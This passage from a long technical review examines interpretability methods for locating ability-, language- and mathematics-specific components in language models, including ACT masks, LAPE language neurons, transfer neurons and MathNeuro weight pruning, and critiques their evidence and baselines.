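At least some channels in the Qwen2.5 masks must have a very large natural scale, because two models can differ by an average of 1,000 on a channel only if at least one of them has values there that average 500 or more in magnitude. ACT doesn't correct for scale, so it is unclear how many of the other 17,500 or so channels were also selected because of it. Repeating the ranking with each difference divided by the channel's usual variation would give a good idea of how many were.

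### Languages more than subjects

If the masks really mark abilities, different abilities should have different masks. Jin and colleagues compared four masks from the main Qwen2.5 pair. The table gives the share of each mask that also appears in the other, with the number of channels in brackets:

| | English mathematics | English science | Arabic mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English science | 67.6% (11,827) | | |
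| Arabic mathematics | 25.3% (4,434) | 31.3% (5,476) | |
| Arabic science | 21.0% (3,669) | 26.5% (4,635) | 80.9% (14,157) |

They conclude that the channels for different abilities are "naturally disentangled". This fairly describes English and Arabic, but not mathematics and science. Four fifths of the Arabic science mask is also in the Arabic mathematics mask, so the science mask is more accurately called a mask for reading Arabic in these two domains. The same pattern appeared across all 11 languages, at both model sizes and in the code-specialised models.

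Even the lower overlaps are far above chance. Two random masks of this size would share about 1% of their channels, so an overlap of 21% is about 21 times the chance level.

The published counts also imply that all four masks have some channels in common. The English mathematics mask shares 4,434 channels with Arabic mathematics and 3,669 with Arabic science, a total of 8,103. But Jin and colleagues report that only 4,625 of its channels are in at least one of the two Arabic masks, so the other 3,478 in the total are channels counted twice because they are in both. The same calculation for the other masks puts the number of channels in all four at between 2,767 and 2,958, about a sixth of each mask. Only about 2,000 of the 17,505 Arabic mathematics channels are absent from the other three masks, compared with about 4,800 for English mathematics.

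Natural scale and fixed offsets could each explain part of this core. Qwen's description of the model says that the query, key and value projections have biases, which are trained constants added to each channel. If the two models' biases for a channel differ by 50, a difference of around 50 can appear on every text, and the channel will rank highly for every ability.

The separation between languages may also have a fairly trivial cause. Scores for tokens in Arabic script probably vary most when the text is Arabic, so the vocabulary outputs alone could make the Arabic and English masks differ. Recalculating the overlaps without these outputs would show how much separation remains inside the layers.

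Another useful baseline would be the overlap between two masks made from separate samples of English mathematics. The 67.6% overlap between mathematics and science would point to a real difference between the domains if this baseline were 95%, but to almost no difference if it were 70%. The two domains are also similar, since the science questions come from physics, chemistry and biology and can involve calculation. Comparing mathematics with something like history or poetry would be a harder test of whether the masks depend much on the subject.

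Abilities are even less separate in the LLaMA-2 models. In the three pairs that Jin and colleagues examined, masks for English mathematics, science and code overlapped by 82% to 89%. They suggest that many of these channels are in shared parts of the network, such as the vocabulary outputs. They could well be right, because LLaMA-2-13B has 32,000 vocabulary outputs, enough to fill a mask of 1% of its channels (about 25,800).

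None of these overlaps shows that the channels are specific. Testing that would require switching off the Arabic science channels and measuring the effect on English mathematics. Jin and colleagues report no ablations. They do copy the channels into another model, which restores part of a lost ability, but this is evidence for the weaker kind of sufficiency.

### A looser threshold

The choice of 1% affects how separate the masks appear. For their transfer experiments, Jin and colleagues combined the masks for science in nine languages, leaving out English and Chinese. The combined set covered 4.73% of the model's parameters with 1% masks and only 11.35% with 9% masks.

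Nine 9% masks would together cover 81% of the channels if they didn't overlap, and about 57% if they were random. The actual masks must therefore overlap heavily. If shares of parameters and shares of channels were the same, the average channel in the combined set would belong to about seven of the nine masks, or about two for the 1% masks.

The share of parameters differs from the share of channels because channels vary in how many parameters they have. A normalisation channel has a single weight. A row in most of the matrices has 3,584 weights, and a row of the down projection has 18,944. An embedding channel has 152,064, one for each entry in the vocabulary. As a result, 4.73% of the parameters could correspond to very different numbers of channels, and the estimate for the 1% masks is unreliable.

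On average, a channel in the combined set of nine 9% masks must belong to at least three of them. The set takes up 11.35% of the parameters. It would hold the most channels if it included every normalisation channel, since these have very few parameters, and otherwise only rows of 3,584 weights. Even then, it would contain about a quarter of all channels, while nine masks with no overlap would cover 81%.

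These nine masks are for different languages, which looked well separated in the 1% comparison of English and Arabic. The separation seems to come from the channels with the most extreme differences, and it fades when the masks include more of the network.

### The same channels in other pairs

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the channels are stable. They made one set of masks by comparing the general Qwen2.5 model with the mathematics model, and another by comparing it with the code model. Masks for the same ability overlapped far more than chance would predict, although the amount varied between languages. Overlaps were consistently high among the LLaMA-2 models. The researchers infer that the channels are already present in the pretrained model and that specialisation mostly reuses them.

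This evidence is weaker than it looks because both Qwen2.5 comparisons include the same general model. Suppose a channel has a value of 2 in both specialised models, but the general model's own instruction tuning moved it to 10. Both comparisons then show a difference of 8, even if neither specialisation changed the channel. The LLaMA-2 comparisons have the same weakness, since each compares a fine-tuned model with the original LLaMA-2-13B. Channels with naturally large values would also appear repeatedly across masks. A better test would use two pairs with no model in common, such as the mathematics model against the general one, and the code model against the pretrained one.

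### Changed activations and changed weights

In the Qwen2.5 pair, the channels with the largest activation differences were mostly different from those whose weights changed most in training. Jin and colleagues measured the weight change in each channel as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They then compared the top 1% of channels by this measure with the top 1% by activation difference. The overlap was only 3.8% to 5.6% across the four abilities.

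The overlap varied more across the wider results. Within the same pair, it ranged from 2.7% for Chinese mathematics to 21.7% for Hungarian mathematics. Among the LLaMA-2 models, it was 9% to 10% for WizardMath, a mathematics model, and 30% to 36% for WizardLM, which Jin and colleagues used for code.

They interpret the low overlaps as a sign that activation differences can find parameters that are important to an ability but that fine-tuning has not trained well. There is a less favourable explanation. If a channel has the row of weights w and the input x in one model, and w′ and x′ in the other, the difference between its two outputs is

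w′·x′ − w·x = (w′ − w)·x′ + w·(x′ − x)

The first term on the right comes from the change in the channel's own weights. The second comes from changes in its input, which earlier parts of the network produce. Suppose the channel's row of weights is (2, 0, 1) in both models. If the input is (1, 2, 1) in one model and (4, 2, 1) in the other, the outputs are 3 and 9. The activation difference of 6 comes entirely from the inputs. ACT may select this channel, but copying its row from one model to the other would change nothing.

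Some activation differences come from a configuration setting rather than the weights. The setting controls how attention represents the distance between tokens, and its published value is 1,000,000 for the general Qwen2.5 model and 10,000 for the mathematics model. It affects the output of the attention blocks, and therefore the inputs to later channels, but copying rows of weights doesn't copy the setting.

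The measure of weight change is biased too, because it favours long rows. If every weight changed by 0.01, a row of 3,584 weights would score about 0.6, a down-projection row about 1.4 and a normalisation channel 0.01. This bias may explain part of the disagreement between the two rankings. The low overlaps show that the rankings select different channels, but they do not show that activation differences select the more important ones.

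### Differences that appear on any text

Some differences between two models may not depend on the input text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts about baking, others that gave risky financial advice, and one that had learned to express a love of cats. The researchers ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 unrelated web texts, recorded the residual stream halfway through the network at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position. Unlike ACT, this method keeps the signs of the differences, so fluctuations in opposite directions cancel out and any constant shift remains.

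The shift revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues added it to the cat-loving model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee". They also gave such results to an AI agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning and could ask the models up to five questions. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked these results but could ask up to 50 questions.

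Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same topic, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that topic. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the shift with those from before fine-tuning. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no greater than in control tests.

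If a mathematics model had such a shift, it would add to the activation differences on Arabic science, English science and cake recipes. ACT could then select the same channels for every ability, even though those channels reflected only the model's constant shift towards mathematics.

It is uncertain whether this happens in the Qwen2.5 pair. Qwen2.5-Math was trained more broadly than the narrow fine-tunes that Minder and colleagues studied. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes continued pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical data. Minder and colleagues found that broader training leaves weaker traces. Ordinary chat training left no clear traces, and training on biomedical, food or satellite images left almost none. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. The shift was also generally most informative near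 the beginning of a text, whereas ACT uses the answers.

In the LLaMA-2 results, the masks from WizardMath overlap by 86% to 89%, and those from Tulu-2, a more general model, overlap by 88% to 89%. These results don't point to narrow training as the main cause of shared channels either, because the WizardMath masks should then overlap much more than the Tulu-2 masks.

An easy check for constant differences would be to run both models on unrelated text and subtract each channel's difference there from its difference on the target ability. A channel that differs by 12 on both Arabic science and unrelated text would score 0, while one that differs by 3 on Arabic science and 0.2 on unrelated text would score 2.8. ACT ranks channels for each ability separately, so it ranks the first channel higher. The subtraction would remove fixed offsets and probably reduce the influence of natural scale.

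## Do languages have neurons of their own?

ACT compares two models, but researchers can also look within a single model for language neurons, which respond mainly to one language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies use or try to improve.

### Counting how often a neuron fires

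LAPE counts a neuron as active on a token when its gate value is above zero after the nonlinear function. Tang and colleagues ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron was active. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 12% of French tokens and 3% of English tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum, 75%, gives shares of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The neuron's score is the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly its activity is spread over the languages:

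LAPE = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ = 0.179 + 0.293 + 0.129 ≈ 0.60

Here pₖ is the share of language k. With three languages, the score is 1.10 for a neuron equally active in all of them and 0 for a neuron active in only one, so a low score marks a language neuron.

Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity. A neuron with rates of 0.6%, 0.12% and 0.03% also scores 0.60, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore required a high activation rate in at least one language (51.5% in LLaMA-2-70B) and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. This gave about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons. As with ACT's masks, the size of the set is not evidence of localisation. Only 836 belonged to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant language in the training data needs fewer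 neurons of its own.

They then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
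| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language got worse most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons had little effect. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as removing the French neurons did (French answers scored 2.57 and 2.50, respectively). The neurons are therefore necessary for good answers in a language, but they are not specific to that language.

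Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, report a much cleaner separation. They ranked neurons by how strongly they activated, not how often they fired, and removed 2% of neurons for each of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and code). They measured the damage as a rise in loss, where a rise of 1 means the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability on average. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, removing a set raised the loss on its own kind of text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 more than removing random neurons did, and left the loss on the other kinds almost unchanged. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

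This comparison included no pairs of similar languages, such as French and Spanish or Chinese and Japanese. A neuron that is used for both Chinese and Japanese will seem specific to Chinese if Japanese isn't tested.

### Neurons that a firing rate misses

In most current models, the gate's nonlinear function lets through small negative values, which still affect the block's output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that only about a quarter of gate values are positive, and LAPE counts the rest as inactive.

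LAPE can miss neurons whose values clearly separate English from other languages. Suppose a neuron has values around −0.20 on English text and −0.02 on French and Chinese. Its firing rate is zero in all three languages, so LAPE discards it. Suppose another neuron has values around 3 on English and 0.5 on the other two. It fires on every token, so its LAPE score is 1.10, the highest possible.

The distribution-aware method avoids this by comparing the full range of values. For each neuron, it builds a histogram of the values in each language and measures how much each pair of histograms overlaps, from 0 (no values in common) to 1 (identical). Here is a hypothetical neuron, with its values sorted into three bins:

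| Language | Low values | Middle values | High values |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| French | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Spanish | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two percentages in each bin. For English and French, it is 5 + 15 + 5 = 25%, or 0.25. English and Spanish also overlap by 0.25, while French and Spanish overlap by 0.90.

The method next splits the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible, judging each split by the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. Separating English from the other two gives 0.25, while separating either French or Spanish from the others gives 0.90, so the method chooses the first split. It then assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which here contains only English. If the smaller group has several languages, the neuron counts as shared between them. Finally,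 the method keeps the neurons with the smallest overlaps (the lowest 1% in the main experiments). The real histograms have 400 bins and cover seven languages, with 100,000 tokens per language.

Assigning a neuron to the smaller group is a convention. The neuron in the example counts as an English neuron, even though its values are low on English and high on French and Spanish. Calling it a neuron for languages other than English would be just as accurate.

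### Damage to one language at a time

To test the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. Removing the 2,972 single-language neurons this way, one language at a time, raised the loss by about 1.2 on average on the target language and by 0.006 on the others. Per neuron, this damaged the target language 4.9 times as much as removing LAPE's 4,587 neurons did on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages.

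Damage per neuron tends to be higher for smaller sets, because the first few neurons removed usually do the most harm. But when the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons from each method, the new method's ratio of damage on the target language to damage elsewhere was still 4 to 8 times LAPE's. Many of LAPE's neurons also had little effect. Removing the 3,598 that the new method rejected raised the loss on the target language by only 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the 989 that both methods chose.

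LAPE found 61 English neurons in this model, and removing them did not measurably harm its English. Removing the neurons found by the new method raised the English loss on Wikipedia by 1.47, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a quarter of what it was. Roughly two thirds of these neurons have negative average values on English text, so a method that counts positive values can't identify them.

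The researchers also used the English neurons to change the language the model wrote in. To switch from English to another language, they set the English neurons to their average values in other languages and the target language's neurons to their usual values in that language. This worked 75% of the time with the negative English neurons, 15% with the positive ones and 1% with LAPE's. Switching into English worked at least 96% of the time with the positive neurons and with LAPE's, and 71% with the negative ones. These results fit the idea that many of the negative neurons are really neurons for other languages, whose values stay low while the text is English.

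Chinese has hardly any neurons of its own in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its single-language neurons raised the Chinese loss by only 0.01, because 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese are shared with another language. More than half belong to a group associated with only Chinese and Japanese. Removing the 232 neurons in this group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, so using them to delete Chinese would damage Japanese too. The two languages probably share these neurons because they have many written characters in common.

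LAPE also depends on where in the feed-forward block a researcher measures activity. It uses the gate value, but the down projection receives that value multiplied by the up value. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates based on it hardly differ between languages. When the researchers selected neurons by the product, LAPE lost about 80% of its selectivity and the new method lost 29%.

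### Ability in a language, or choice of language

A large rise in loss on a language may mean only that the model has stopped writing in it, not that it has stopped understanding it. For example, a model that drifts into English gives low probability to Chinese tokens, even if it correctly represents what the sentence should mean.

Tang and colleagues removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese from LLaMA-2-70B and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the view and its emotions as a climber on the summit of Everest. The answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English, but it described an excited climber on Everest, so the model had understood the question. In another experiment, they raised the activations of the neurons for the expected language to their usual values for that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to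 99%, but the quality rating rose only from 4.16 to 4.28.

In March 2025, Mondal and colleagues tested whether language neurons could improve performance on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which asks for the answer to a question about a passage. Neither changing the neurons' values nor fine-tuning only these neurons gave a consistent gain, and fine-tuning random neurons worked equally well. Setting the language neurons to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, without a matching fall in task accuracy.

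*CRANE* found a similar gap in LLaMA-2-7B. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons left accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test at 38.3%, slightly above the original 37.2%. CRANE instead selects neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output, and it counts each column of the feed-forward matrices as a neuron. Removing its Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, but also lowered the score on an English knowledge test from 45.8% to 35.2% and on a Chinese test from 34.7% to 28.2%. So the neurons that mattered for the Vietnamese task were far from specific to Vietnamese. The original model scored only about ten points above guessing on the Chinese and Vietnamese tests, so those tests measure its ability only roughly.

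Removing a language's distribution-aware neurons from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score in that language by an average of 4.9 points on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, and 9.4 points on school mathematics problems. Scores in other languages hardly changed. The original Belebele score was 47.0% and guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The same intervention cut the probability of the right token to less than a third of its former value. Understanding therefore suffered much less than the rise in loss might suggest.

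Armstrong and colleagues saw something similar when they tested English school mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 37.3% without its English neurons and 36.0% without the same number of random neurons. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding figures were 32.0% and 34.0%. These two models could apparently still solve the problems after losing neurons that were very important for predicting English text. But Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell to 16.0% without its English neurons, against 29.3% without random ones. Removing its Chinese neurons also lowered its accuracy on these English problems by 10 points. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that it learned some of its mathematics from Chinese text.

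### Gains from turning the neurons up

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Mondal and colleagues. They used LAPE to find neurons for 21 languages, then added each neuron's average value in the target language to its current value. For example, a German neuron might average 1.5 on German text and be at 0.4 on one token and 0.9 on the next. Addition changes these values to 1.9 and 2.4. Replacement, the older technique, sets both to 1.5, which erases the difference between the tokens.

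Their first test was to make Llama-3.1-8B answer simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in a different language from the question. Addition combined with zeroing the input language's neurons succeeded in 55.4% of cases with the largest set of neurons. Replacement succeeded in 42.8%. It was easier to force the model into languages that are common in training data than into rare ones.

Removing English neurons sometimes made the model answer English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. Removing the French neurons as well shifted the replies mainly to Russian. The neurons therefore seem to affect which of several competing languages the model answers in. They aren't the only factor, since the model still gave some answers in English.

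On translation, question answering, reading and inference, Gurgurov and colleagues found modest gains of up to 10–20% or no effect for most pairs of languages. Activating the target language's own neurons usually helped. They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' results to testing a wider range of languages, adding values instead of replacing them, and using models that weren't fine-tuned on the tasks. All three could matter, but activating almost any language's neurons improved results in Hindi and Urdu, which is hard to explain if each set carries ability in one language.

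Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, ran a more revealing translation test. They asked models to translate from English with two kinds of prompt, one that named the target language and one that said only "the target language". They then set the target language's LAPE neurons to high values. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100, for Qwen2.5-7B:

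| Translation into | Language not named: before | after | Language named: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| French | 13.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| Italian | 1.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| Turkish | 0.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

When the prompt didn't name the target language, amplifying that language's neurons supplied the missing information. Scores rose to about the level the model reached when the prompt named the language. When the prompt already named it, amplification added little or nothing, except in Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Indonesian. The model could barely translate into Swahili, and amplifying the Swahili neurons didn't change that. On a test of regional knowledge, amplifying a language's own neurons improved accuracy by an average of only 0.2 to 1.0 points across six models.

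These results could explain part of the translation gains in *Language Arithmetics*. Its prompts named the target language, but the models in those tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, had no instruction tuning, so they may still have sometimes answered in the wrong language.

Evidence from training the neurons is more mixed. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on text in 12 less common languages, changing only the weights of each language's LAPE neurons. The average FLORES score for translation from English rose from 11.6 to 16.6. But training the same number of random neurons raised it to 15.8, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right neurons. The choice mattered more for avoiding harm, since the Belebele score stayed at about 67% with the language neurons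 but fell to 60% with the random ones. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that Mondal and colleagues had studied only three languages, all well represented in training data, and had trained small add-on matrices instead of the neurons' own weights.

### Into a shared space and out again

A model could need some neurons to understand Japanese and others to write it. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) proposes that early layers move text from a language-specific space into a shared space close to English, middle layers process its meaning there, and late layers move the result into the output language's space.

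They looked for neurons that move the residual stream between a language's own space and the shared space. For Japanese, they averaged the residual stream at each layer over Japanese sentences to find the centre of the Japanese space, and over matching English and Japanese sentences to find the centre of the shared one. A neuron scored highly if adding its contribution turned the stream towards the centre of the target space. In layers 1 to 20 of LLaMA3-8B, they selected inbound neurons, which turn the stream towards the shared space. In layers 21 to 32, they selected outbound neurons, which turn it towards the Japanese space. They did the same separately for Korean, Dutch and Italian.

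Tezuka and Inoue then set the top 1,000 inbound neurons, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, to zero and asked factual questions. The table includes only questions that the model had originally answered fairly well, and gives the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language | Original score | Without inbound neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
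| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Italian | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The inbound neurons are clearly necessary for answering these questions, but the pattern across languages doesn't fit the theory very well. Dutch and Italian already lie close to English in the early layers, so they should need the least moving, but ablation hurt them most. Perhaps these neurons do something more general than moving text between spaces. Running the same ablation on English questions would help check this, because English needs no such transfer.

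Most of the inbound neurons aren't language neurons in LAPE's sense. Tezuka and Inoue measured how closely each neuron's activity followed whether a sentence was in the target language, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The inbound neurons scored 0.03 to 0.05 for Dutch, Korean and Italian, and 0.16 for Japanese. The outbound neurons scored 0.16 to 0.25, and the 100 strongest scored up to 0.40. Of all the neurons in the Dutch or Italian inbound set, 75% were in both.

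A search for neurons that respond to one language would therefore find mainly outbound neurons and miss many of the neurons needed to understand a question. The location of LAPE's neurons supports this for newer models. *Language Arithmetics* found most of them in layers 17 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. But Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer alone of LLaMA-2-70B, so the LAPE neurons of older models may include more inbound ones.

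The middle layers still encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, eighth and last of its 16 layers, at least 98% of Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closer to the centre of their own language's cluster than to the centres of the other two. The clusters overlapped somewhat more in the eighth layer. Sentences with the same meaning can move closer together and still keep information about their language, which the model needs to reply in that language. This information probably doesn't depend on any one neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language neurons spread through the model it studied, but none that controlled the output language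 by itself.

### What would reconcile the results

Neurons that respond to one language may mainly help the model write in it, while understanding and reasoning depend more on neurons that several languages share. This would fit most of the findings. It would explain why removing the language neurons greatly damages text prediction, as Tang and colleagues and the distribution-aware study found, and why amplifying them helps most when the model would otherwise write in the wrong language. It would also explain why Mondal and colleagues got negative results on XNLI, where a model can answer with a number or a label, and on XQuAD, where it can copy the answer from the passage.

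The division can't be complete, because removing the distribution-aware neurons also lowered scores on a multiple-choice reading test, and amplifying Turkish neurons improved translation even when the prompt named Turkish. To measure how much the neurons contribute to understanding, researchers could remove a model's Vietnamese neurons, ask questions in Vietnamese and require answers in English. If the answers stayed correct, the neurons would matter only for writing Vietnamese. The reverse test would ask questions in English, require answers in Vietnamese, and score the language and the content separately. Both tests would need random neurons as a control, and a related language to show whether the neurons are specific to Vietnamese.

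## Does deleting a few components remove maths or code alone?

Some neurons respond to only one language, which isn't very surprising because languages differ in almost every word. Mathematics is harder to separate, since a school mathematics problem uses ordinary English and requires reading, planning and writing as well as arithmetic. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that prefer one of four groups of academic subjects, such as quantitative or biomedical ones. A neuron with no preference would have 25% of its activity on each group. Of the 939,008 neurons in their three models, none had more than 60% on one group, whereas about 1% passed this threshold when the groups were languages and code. Removing the neurons that came closest to 60% did at most 2.4 times as much damage to their preferred group as to the others. For languages and code, the ratio was at least 37.

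Studies of individual weights and of attention heads report more success with mathematics.

### Subtracting what other tasks need

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a method called MathNeuro, which selects single weights. It scores each weight by its size times the size of the input it multiplies:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens of a text. The method adds up these scores over many texts. The formula comes from Wanda, a technique that shrinks models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. MathNeuro looks for the highest scores instead. In each layer, it lists the top K% of weights for mathematics problems and the top K% for other text, then removes everything on the second list from the first. Here is a hypothetical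 layer with five weights:

| Weight | Size | Input on mathematics | Input on other text | Mathematics score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Suppose each list holds two weights, with A and B on the mathematics list and A and D on the other list. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves only B to delete. Weight A has the highest mathematics score, but it is not deleted because the model also uses it for other text.

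The result depends on the length of the lists. With two places, the mathematics list is A and B, and the other list is A and D, so the method selects B. With three places, the mathematics list is A, B and C, and the other list is A, D and B, so the method selects C and spares B. Longer lists can therefore drop weights that shorter ones selected. This may be why pruning Llama 3.2 1B became slightly less effective once K, the list length, passed 10%.

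A weight's size is the same for every text, so its two scores can differ only because of its input. MathNeuro therefore tends to pick large weights whose inputs are more active on mathematics. Like the searches for language neurons, it measures only activity.

Christ and colleagues tested the selection by setting the chosen weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This removed nearly all ability on GSM8K (school word problems solved in writing), but reduced performance on RACE (reading comprehension) and MMLU about as much as deleting the same number of random weights did. Deleting the top mathematics weights without the subtraction destroyed the other abilities too. LAPE, the method for finding language neurons, gave inconsistent results across models.

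In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the model, or roughly 20 million weights. They were spread evenly over the layers, which Christ and colleagues take as a sign that the model distributes mathematics throughout. But the method takes the same share of candidates from each layer, so some of the evenness comes from the method itself. The selection was stable, since with 100 or more texts, two random samples gave sets of weights that overlapped by about 95%.

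### How much the other tests lost

In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the pruning in English, German, French and Hindi. They also removed the quantitative subjects from MMLU, which Christ and colleagues had left in. The table shows some of their English results, with scores in percent. RACE and MMLU have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

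| Model | K | GSM8K before → after | Other test before → after | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1% | 34.0 → 1.3 | RACE 37.9 → 37.1 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1% | 34.0 → 2.5 | MMLU 45.8 → 40.2 | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 34.0 → 2.8 | MMLU 45.8 → 33.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 73.5 → 2.5 | MMLU 71.0 → 66.2 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 76.5 → 1.5 | RACE 44.8 → 42.7 | 11% |

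The pruning is clearly selective, but the smallest model can lose a good deal of general knowledge from it. That loss is substantial even though deleting the same number of weights at random also does harm.

Shomali and colleagues also deleted random portions of the selected weights. The GSM8K score fell roughly in proportion to the share they deleted, so the effect doesn't come from a few crucial weights.

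### What a GSM8K score measures

A model can fail GSM8K without losing its mathematical ability. After pruning, Llama 3.2 1B answered a question about saving for a wallet by repeating a sentence about a $15 gift until it reached the output limit. RACE and MMLU only require choosing an option, so a model that can't write out several steps might still pass both.

Two results from Christ and colleagues are evidence against this explanation. Pruning also lowered scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, and in one example the pruned model still wrote a coherent paragraph about a medical diagnosis. Christ and colleagues also tested five tasks outside mathematics and found performance mostly intact. But none of these tasks requires a long written answer, and on one, MuTual, the models seem to have been guessing even before pruning.

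The measured effect of deleting weights can also depend on how answers are scored. Shomali and colleagues scored GSM8K answers both strictly, accepting only the expected wording, and flexibly, accepting any suitable number in the text. Deleting about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised the strict score from 73.5% to 87.7%, but the flexible score only from 81.5% to 85.3%. Most of the apparent gain came from the model following the examples' format more closely and finishing before the length limit.

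*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The experiments removed whole layers from models and checked only the first token of the answer to simple sums, so the models didn't have to write out any steps. Arithmetic itself got worse, and the layers that mattered most for it largely matched those that mattered for GSM8K. The same test on a model pruned with MathNeuro would show whether it had lost its arithmetic or its ability to organise a solution.

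### Turning the weights up

If the selected weights support mathematics, making them larger might improve maths performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter one. GSM8K scores rose by 4% to 17% of their original values, while RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed.

The absolute gain was 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 of the 200 test questions. The researchers tried several multipliers and several values of K and reported the best result, which tends to exaggerate a gain of this size. Scaling random weights also helped in some models. When Shomali and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, Llama 3.2 1B improved by up to 9.7% of its original score, but the changes in two larger models ranged from −1.4% to +2.4%. In the examples they read, scaling mainly corrected calculation errors and left the reasoning unchanged.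 The deletion results are therefore much stronger evidence than the scaling results.

### Finding heads by switching off groups

Bair and colleagues searched for attention heads instead of weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Testing each one to find the head whose removal does the most damage, and repeating the search until five heads are found, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. They reduced this to between 100 and 400 by switching off random groups of heads and calculating each head's effect from the group results.

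A hypothetical model with six heads shows how this can work with fewer tests than heads:

| Heads switched off | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| A and B | 50 |
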